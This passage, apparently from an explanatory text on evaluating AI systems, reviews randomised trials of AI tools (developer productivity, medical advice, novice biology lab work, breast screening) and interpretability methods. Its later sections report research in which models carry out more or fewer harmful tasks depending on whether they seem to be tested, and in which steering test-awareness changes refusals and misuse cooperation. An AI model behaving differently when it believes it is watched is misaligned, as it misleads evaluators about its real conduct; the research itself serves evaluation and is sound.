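Before the trial starts, the hospital publishes its main outcome, sample size and analysis in a public registry. This is pre-registration, and it lets readers see whether the team changed its plan after looking at the results. The guidelines also recommend a stricter standard of significance for new claims about AI. The usual standard is a P-value below 0.05, which means that a system with no effect would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. The guidelines ask for 0.005. For 80% power, this multiplies the required sample by

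$$\left(\frac{2.81 + 0.84}{1.96 + 0.84}\right)^2 \approx 1.7.$$

That burden is reasonable for a finding that governments or whole industries will rely on. A hospital that must decide this year will often learn more from the effect size and its confidence interval than from whether the result passes either threshold.

The main analysis should compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, which is called intention to treat. If the hospital left out physicians who ignored the flag, it would be comparing the more attentive physicians in one group with all the physicians in the other.

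The guidelines ask each study to state the population, task, organisation and AI system that its findings apply to, and they supply a template sentence for the purpose. Hospital B's result might read:

> Among adults with pneumonia who came to Hospital B's emergency department last winter, showing physicians the flag from version 2.3 shortened the time to the first antibiotic by 35 minutes (95% interval 15 to 55), compared with days without the flag. Claims about other hospitals, seasons or versions need further evidence.

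If a published claim can't be put in this form, it probably goes further than the trial does.

### Experienced software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR trial, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on it. Those who could mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The team estimated

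$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1.$$

Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the analysis corrected for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so a company that surveyed them would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

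The 19% is the effect of allowing developers to use AI. In the screen recordings that the team checked, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed, and they broke the ban in 3 of 54 recordings (6%). If allowing AI made no difference to tasks on which nobody used it, the effect of using it was roughly 19/(0.84 − 0.06), or 24%.

An earlier trial at Google got the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and found that those with AI features finished about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. Both results could be right. METR's developers chose tasks in code they knew very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Engineers given a set task have less of that familiarity to draw on.

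METR (2026) reported a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because half their tasks would be without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

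For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The trial would measure an average saving of 30% if the developer submitted all ten, but only 10% if the developer held back the four on which AI helps most. Random assignment doesn't correct this distortion, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

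METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It is considering other designs. One would have each developer use AI for every task or for none. Nobody would then have a reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power. Giving everyone set tasks would also prevent withholding, but developers would no longer be doing work they actually needed to do, which was the main strength of the first trial.

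### More code and more progress

In the first METR trial, developers took longer when they could use AI, but they produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. If the team had measured productivity in lines of code, it would probably have reported a large gain. Lines of code are an intermediate outcome, which is useful evidence only to the extent that changing it also changes the final outcome people want. Becker and colleagues mention earlier field studies that found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (changes a developer asks a project to accept). AI can raise all of these measures by making code wordier or by leading people to divide the same work into smaller pieces.

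Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

Research output could increase much less than the amount of code. In a simple model, research output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. If code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the new code also needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and research output only doubles.

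Kwa tried several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if the models are right, the figure comes from comparing two periods at one company, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes there since 2021.

### People seeking medical advice

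The trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether language models help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two of them. The team randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a comparison group that used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. The team collected 600 responses per group.

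The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then to simulated patients, which were language models that acted as the user and consulted another model.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The comparison group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (interval 1.45 to 2.13). The trial therefore found no benefit from using the models on the first outcome and harm on the second, whereas someone who had tested only the models would have expected a large benefit.

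Most people gave two responses, which the main comparisons seem to have treated as independent. In the worst case, where each person's two responses always agreed, accounting for this would double the variance and widen the interval to about 1.3 to 2.3, so the assumption of independence can't explain the result. The study is limited more by its small number of scenarios and by having no participants who were actually ill.

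The transcripts show where the conversations failed. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message left out necessary information. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

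Participants then had trouble recognising good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 39% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict these failures. Models scored above 80% on exam questions about some conditions for which their users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The simulated patients varied far less than people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

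### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, and governments and AI companies worry that these models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together mimic how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

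The trial was carefully designed. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. To limit spillover, the groups worked in separate spaces, and the team blocked language models on the second group's devices. Two couriers collected and mixed the samples, so the assessors did not know which group had produced each one.

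The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five people without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The team had expected success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. With only five successes in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. An ordinary trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that language models made no difference.

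The intermediate outcomes look more favourable to the language models. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people completed 21 of these with language models than without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps involve the same people, who had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), but the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The most reasonable interpretation is that language models probably helped a little and that a threefold improvement on a typical task was unlikely. This is much more useful for a biosecurity decision than "not significant", because wrongly concluding that language models have no effect could be more dangerous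 than wrongly concluding that they have one.

The cell-growing task shows why intention to treat matters. When people who dropped out or missed too many sessions were counted as failures, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Random assignment doesn't guarantee that this second comparison is fair, despite its larger difference and lower P value, because the people who kept attending with a language model may differ from those who kept attending without one.

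### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested software in routine care in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also gave the radiologists decision support (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole workflow. In a country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, the same software might save no work.

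*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it (P = 0.052), and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites later results, in which the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

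Finding more cancers is an intermediate outcome, because some of them might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a negative screening and before the next one, are closer to what matters. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* notes that they tend to be aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. If the software helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI was not worse by more than a set margin, so it provides good evidence of safety but only weak evidence that AI reduces interval cancers.

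By a rough calculation, the drop in interval cancers could explain about 0.3 of the 1.4 extra cancers that screening with AI found per 1,000 women. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, so the 5.0 per 1,000 found by screening without AI imply about 2.1 interval cancers, and a 12% reduction in those is about 0.3. The other 1.1 may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, or cancers that would never have caused trouble. The European panel considers the extra cancers a genuine benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but only a longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die. The evidence for a lighter workload is firmer, and for a programme that is short of radiologists, a lighter workload is itself a final outcome.

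### When the system changes before the results appear

Developers release new models while a trial is being run and published. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 more than halfway through the trial. The guidelines for AI trials recommend keeping the system's version fixed, which makes it clear what the trial tested. Allowing updates is closer to how people use these products, but the result is then an average over several systems.

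Readers can still ask which parts of an old result depend on the old system. In the Oxford trial, the models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so greater medical knowledge could add at most five percentage points. The larger losses came from what people told the models and what they did with the answers. There is therefore good reason to expect better results with the public from a newer model that regularly asks about missing symptoms, but little reason to expect them from one that only scores higher on exams. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether newer models would do better with real users.

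Transpara has also changed since the Swedish trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). Under the trial's rules, more cancers would therefore go to two radiologists, so the trial's higher detection rate probably applies to version 2.1 too. There is no sign that the newer version would prevent more interval cancers.

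The METR trials are the clearest warning that results can go out of date quickly. The 19% slowdown measured in early 2025 had probably become a speed-up within a year, so it is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed may well hold for longer, because it concerns people more than software.

### Staged roll-outs and monitoring

An organisation that has already decided to adopt a system can still learn about its effect by introducing it gradually. Suppose a group of 12 hospitals can install the classifier at only three sites each quarter. If the group draws lots for the order, it can compare the first three hospitals with the nine still waiting over the same weeks, so a bad influenza season affects both sets of hospitals. Every hospital eventually gets the classifier, which makes the plan easier to accept than a trial in which half never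 do. But 12 hospitals is a small sample, and the comparison is no longer possible once every hospital has the classifier.

Running the system in silent mode, before clinicians see its outputs, can reveal faults. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each one. The team then ran it silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites and found a distribution shift that required a new threshold. The silent run could not show whether the software helps patients, but it let the team correct the threshold before it affected their care.

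Monitoring after release can detect effects that are too rare or too slow for a trial. Physicians who rely on the flag for two years may become worse at reading X-rays without it, and a three-month trial would miss this. However, monitoring alone compares outcomes over time, so it can't separate the system's effects from those of other changes. If patients start waiting longer for antibiotics, the cause may be the classifier, a staff shortage or a new influenza strain.

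Hospital B could keep a comparison group by hiding the flag on one randomly chosen day in ten. Suppose it treats 1,000 patients with pneumonia a year, and the time to the first antibiotic has a standard deviation of 120 minutes. After a year, the difference between days with and without the flag has a standard error of

$$120 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{900}} \approx 13 \text{ minutes},$$

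even if patients on the same day are no more alike than others. The hospital would reliably notice an effect of about 35 minutes, but not one of 15. It would also need to stop hiding the flag once there was good evidence that patients were better off with it. From then on, it could randomly assign days to the current version or the next one, which would tell it whether each update is an improvement.

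## Finding out what the system relies on

Suppose the trial at Hospital B shows that the flag shortens the wait for antibiotics, and the hospital then buys new scanners. Nobody knows whether the classifier will work as well on their images. It probably will if it recognises inflamed lung tissue, but probably won't if it depends on a mark that the old portable machines left on the image. A mechanistic study tests hypotheses like these about how a system produces its results.

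Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. A part can itself be a mechanism. The classifier is a mechanism that turns pixels into a flag, and it is also part of a wider mechanism that includes the scanners, the physicians who see the flag and the treatment they order. Researchers who examine the classifier's internal numbers learn only about the classifier. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, examining the system's internal numbers would not have revealed that people leave out symptoms. Hospital B needs to understand both mechanisms, because new scanners could disrupt the classifier, and a new rule about who reads flagged X-rays could disrupt the wider mechanism without changing any flags.

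### From rival hypotheses to a forecast

Suppose the developers suspect that the classifier uses the portable scanner's mark. Before running anything, they write down three hypotheses and work out where the predictions differ:

| X-ray | Uses only the lungs | Uses only the mark | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, no mark | Flags it | Doesn't flag it | Flags it less often than with a mark |
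| No pneumonia, mark | Doesn't flag it | Flags it | Flags it more often than without a mark |
| No pneumonia, mark added by computer | Output stays the same | Output changes to a flag | Output sometimes changes |

The developers take 200 unmarked X-rays of patients without pneumonia, and the classifier flags 12 of them (6%). It flags 92 (46%) after the developers add the mark, but only 13 when they add a plain patch of the same size instead. The classifier evidently uses both the lungs and the mark, since adding the mark would have made no difference if it used only the lungs, and it would have flagged nearly all the marked X-rays if it used only the mark.

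The result also yields a forecast. At Hospital A, 10% of patients without pneumonia have the mark on their X-rays, so the false-alarm rate there should be 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 46% = 10%. That matches the held-out test, which suggests that the artificial mark works like a real one. At Hospital B the mark appears on half of all X-rays, whether or not the patient is ill. The false-alarm rate there should be

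$$0.5 \times 6\% + 0.5 \times 46\% = 26\%,$$

with a 95% interval of about 22% to 30%. Hospital B can check this by labelling a sample of its own X-rays. If the real rate turns out to be 40%, some other difference between the hospitals matters too.

The developers should test the hypothesis on X-rays they didn't use to form it, as with any pattern found by searching through data.

### Changing one feature of the input

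Adding the mark is a stress test that changes only one feature of the input. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) ran this kind of test on language models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They wrote 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. One version named a real university, such as Stanford, and the other named a fictitious one, such as "Test University". QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, carried out 36.2% of the real versions and 69.7% of the fictitious ones. The rates were 20.1% and 37.5% for Qwen3-32B, and 12.0% and 20.8% for a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1.

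Because the versions differed only in the name, the name must have caused the difference in results, but the experiment doesn't show why. A model may have taken the fictitious name as a sign of a test, or treated a transcript from a nonexistent university as harmless. An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the real university and putting a sign of testing somewhere else in the task.

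This method can miss a feature that has a substitute. Suppose a classifier flags every X-ray that has either a metal token or a hospital logo on it, and most of Hospital A's X-rays have both. On those X-rays, hiding only the token or only the logo changes nothing, so a developer who tries them one at a time will conclude that the classifier uses neither. The developer has to hide both at once, or add each separately to an image that has neither. The problem is realistic, since many separate parts of Zech and colleagues' X-rays were each enough to identify the hospital.

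### Models that people can read

Developers can avoid some of this work by building a model whose calculations people can follow. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, using records of 14,199 patients. Their model has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of death, each $x_j$ is a fact about the patient, such as age, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each $f_{jk}$ is a chart for one pair of facts. Adding up the values for a patient gives the prediction, so the curves and charts are the whole model and not an approximation to it. The AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than that of a random forest, so readability cost nothing in accuracy here.

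In one of the terms, asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. Researchers had found this pattern in the same data in the 1990s, using a program that learns simple rules. They had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate, but decided against using them on patients because the networks might have learned the same pattern, or a worse one that nobody could see.

The association was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was good enough to make them less likely to die than other patients. But if a hospital used the model to decide who could safely go home, it would send home the kind of patients that intensive care had been keeping alive. A held-out test can't detect this fault, because the predictions are right about the patients in the records. An external validation might not detect it either, since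 other hospitals probably also give patients with asthma extra care. The term was visible because the model was readable, but it took doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma to explain it.

Doctors can correct such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or to a value they consider sensible. If the developers deleted asthma from the data and trained the model again, the model might learn the same pattern from related facts such as wheezing. The method works only if the individual inputs mean something to people. It is much less useful for X-rays, because a radiologist would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel.

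### Attribution maps

For images, researchers often use an attribution map, which colours each pixel according to how much it contributed to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation is one way to compute the map. It starts from the model's score and divides it backwards through the layers. If a unit with a score of 3 received 2 from one region of the image and 1 from another, the first region gets two thirds of the credit.

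Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, applied this to a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs. It recognised horses well on held-out pictures. But for many horse pictures, the map highlighted a line of text in the corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. The classifier must have used other clues for the rest, so someone who looked at only a few maps might have seen only horses highlighted. The team therefore used a program to group similar maps, and the maps that highlighted the tag formed a distinct group.

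The team then tested the hypothesis by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, it reported a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps, which mainly helped the team choose what to edit.

DeGrave and colleagues (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, combined attribution maps with external tests. Early in the pandemic, developers had often taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so a classifier could use signs of the source as a shortcut. DeGrave's team trained classifiers on data of this kind. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same sources but below 0.80 on X-rays from elsewhere. The attribution maps suggested a reason for the drop,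 because they highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. The team also trained a program to alter X-rays until the classifier labeled them positive or negative, and the program often changed the text markers.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that a good external result would not have proved that the classifiers based their predictions on the lungs, because some shortcuts, like the chest tubes, also work in new hospitals. Posture could be another, since staff at most hospitals X-ray very ill patients lying down. A classifier that relied on posture would fail at a clinic where every patient can stand.

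Some attribution maps reveal almost nothing about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and computed the maps again. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They looked much like the output of a program that traces the edges of objects, which involves no learning. Maps based on plain gradients (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly) passed the test.

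A hospital can run the same check on a vendor's maps if it has access to the model. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the trained model and still mislead. A map also shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's output. If it highlights the lungs, the classifier may be responding to inflamed tissue or to the way one scanner renders all tissue. A radiologist may find the map reassuring but can't tell from it which is the case.

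### What a probe can establish

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Researchers collect the activations $h$ for many texts, label each text, and train the probe to predict the label, usually with a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information.

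Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, suspected that probes for evaluation awareness instead detect the prompt's format. Test questions are often multiple-choice or word problems, while real users write freely. Devbunova trained a probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions and users' messages of similar length. The probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the users' messages. But when another model rewrote users' messages as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting messages in an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format.

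Devbunova then trained a probe on data that included all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test prompts, which the first probe had missed entirely. Devbunova's conclusion that the new probe had learned the difference between testing and use is doubtful, because all the conversational test prompts came from one collection of dialogues, which the probe could have learned to recognise. Neither probe classified as tests any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, although these are test prompts too. The second probe may therefore have overfitted its study population in a new way.

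*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used a better-controlled probe, built from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described the reader as a real user or an evaluator. The paper measured how well the probe separated test prompts from real ones, and also compared the probe's score for each prompt with how explicitly the model mentioned being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them the highest correlation was no better than that from random directions in the activations.

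That looks like a clear failure, but there was little to predict. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no mention of a test, and all these answers tie for last place. If a share $p$ of answers mentions a test, and a perfect probe ranks exactly those answers highest, the rank correlation is only about

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)},$$

or 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often (6.1% of answers) and 0.07 for the one that did so least (0.17%). The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the probes predict what a model will mention, but it is weak evidence that they can't.

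### Altering the representation of being tested

To find out whether a model uses some internal information, researchers can change it and see what happens. The usual technique is called steering. They find a direction $v$ in the activations that separates two kinds of text, and add a multiple of it while the model is working:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

With $\alpha$ positive the activations move towards one kind of text, and with $\alpha$ negative towards the other.

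In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering towards the test side made models mention tests more. On a scale from 0 (no mention) to 3 (changing the answer because of the test), the average rose by about 0.2 for Olmo3-32B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. So the direction influences what these models write, even though the probe's scores did not predict it. Steering the other way could not reduce the mentions much because there were hardly any to begin with. Strong steering also damages a model. At some settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers, which an evaluator could mistake for good behaviour.

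Evaluators care more about whether the model's conduct changes. Abdelnabi and Salem made permanent changes to the weights of their three models, strengthening or weakening the units most closely aligned with a probe for test awareness. This had the intended effect on the models' written reasoning. On a set of harmful requests from HarmBench, QwQ considered whether it was in a test 22.9% of the time before the change, never after the team weakened those units, and 54.7% of the time after it strengthened them. The team then repeated the tasks that named real universities and other real organisations. The models carried out these shares of them:

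| Model | Unchanged | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 did twice as many harmful tasks when its awareness of tests was weaker, as one would expect if that awareness makes it behave well. QwQ and the DeepSeek model did more harmful tasks when their awareness was stronger, perhaps because they treated actions in a test as harmless. With 150 tasks, the decreases for these two models in the middle column could be due to chance, but the larger increases could not easily be. A safety test could therefore make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous.

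Some of these changes may be unrelated to recognising tests. A direction that separates test-related text from other text may overlap with one that makes the model refuse requests. Steering along the first direction would then change refusals directly, whether or not the model represented its situation as a test.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to measure this overlap. They took written reasoning in which QwQ-32B mentioned a test and compared each neuron's activity in the sentences that mentioned it with its activity in the other sentences. A neuron here is a single number inside one of the model's layers. They ranked the neurons by the size of the difference, then fixed the top ones at their average value in sentences that didn't mention a test. They did the same with three versions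 of another model, OLMo 3.

The models mentioned tests at rates between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 neurons cut these rates to at most 1.4%, while fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect. Fixing neurons that the team had found using one benchmark also suppressed mentions on others, so the effect was not limited to the data used to find them. Fixing the neurons did not change QwQ's accuracy on tests of general ability.

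QwQ also refused fewer harmful requests. One possible explanation is that its reasoning no longer contained remarks about tests, which might have prompted it to refuse. To check this, Feng and colleagues looked only at questions on which the model did not mention a test before or after the intervention, so a loss of remarks could not explain a drop in refusals. On these questions, fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

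The team then repeated the intervention while leaving the model's tendency to refuse as it was. Let $\Delta$ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and $\hat{r}$ a direction of length 1 that separates refusals from compliance. The modified intervention uses only

$$\Delta - (\hat{r} \cdot \Delta)\,\hat{r},$$

which is the change with its component along the refusal direction removed. If the original intervention moved the output by −2 along the refusal direction and by 3 along some other, the modified one moves it only by the 3. Mentions of tests stayed just as rare, but some of the refusals came back. By comparing the two interventions on 440 questions, Feng and colleagues divided up the fall in refusals:

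| Possible cause | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions tests | 4–10% |
| The neurons directly affect refusal | 48–57% |
| Weaker unspoken recognition, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

If an intervention of this kind lowered the refusal rate by 10 points, about 5 of them would come from the direct effect. At most about 5 could come from stopping the model from silently recognising the test. This second number may be much lower, because the third row also includes any other side effects. The first row is also an upper limit, and its intervals include zero.

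The measurement of unspoken recognition is the weakest part of the study. It relies on a probe with an AUC of 0.81. Before the model had written anything, disturbing the selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while disturbing random ones lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the first drop could therefore come from disturbing any 30,000 neurons. The study's division of causes also comes from one model and one benchmark.

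Both studies weakened QwQ-32B's test awareness, but the effects went in opposite directions. The model carried out slightly fewer harmful tasks in Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment, and refused less in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The first result may be due to chance, and the tasks and methods differed. Still, an evaluator could not use either study to adjust QwQ's safety score, since the two adjustments would go in opposite directions.

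Anthropic tried a similar intervention on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Inhibiting the model's representations of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other behaviour. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would suspect a test just as often when a real criminal asked for help, and the test would still predict how it behaves in real use.

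Thezvi remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to inhibit the same representations while replaying real misuse requests that the model originally refused. If it now agreed to many of them, the suspicion must have been helping it refuse in real use as well, which would support the second interpretation. If it kept refusing, the first would become more likely.

The pattern was similar in Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that inhibiting the representations increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with the intervention, Mythos Preview showed misaligned behaviour less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. This is some reassurance that Mythos Preview's good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the tests, but the reassurance is limited because the intervention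 may not have removed that recognition. Thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them.

A model with altered activations is also a different system from the one people use. Its behaviour can show that a test result is fragile, but the rate of bad behaviour after steering is not an estimate of the rate in real use.

### Taking a network apart

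Each method so far tests only one feature or one direction. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that such results, even taken together, do not show how a whole system works, and that we need to understand this to predict its behaviour in new situations. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), finding the parts that perform them (localisation), and rebuilding the mechanism from those parts to see if it works (recomposition).

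Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah and colleagues noticed that some of its neurons responded to curves. These neurons might instead have been recognising a limited set of curved objects that were common in the photographs, in which case they would not be expected to respond to artificial curves that belong to no object. The team drew such curves in various colours, with and without filling, and the neurons responded to all of them.

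The team then traced the connections back to the input. The first layers detect short line segments, later layers combine these into longer lines and rough curves, and the next layers combine those into curves. To check this account, one of the researchers used it to set the connections of an empty network by hand, and the resulting network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the account would very probably have failed if it were false. That seems right for this circuit, but the circuit contains only about 50,000 of the network's roughly 7 million adjustable numbers, and the work took experts a long time.

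Kästner and Crook also describe a case in which such research explained a failure. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. An attribution map would highlight the label but not explain why the written word outweighs the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and implies that other labels will cause similar mistakes. Kästner and Crook write that ordinary reliability testing could not have foreseen this. A tester could have found the mistake by trying a label, but knowing about these neurons gives testers a reason to try one.

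Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make this kind of work faster. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations $h$ from a long list of features $z$, only a few of which are active at a time. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features. The features often seem to correspond to recognisable topics, and researchers can switch them on or off one at a time.

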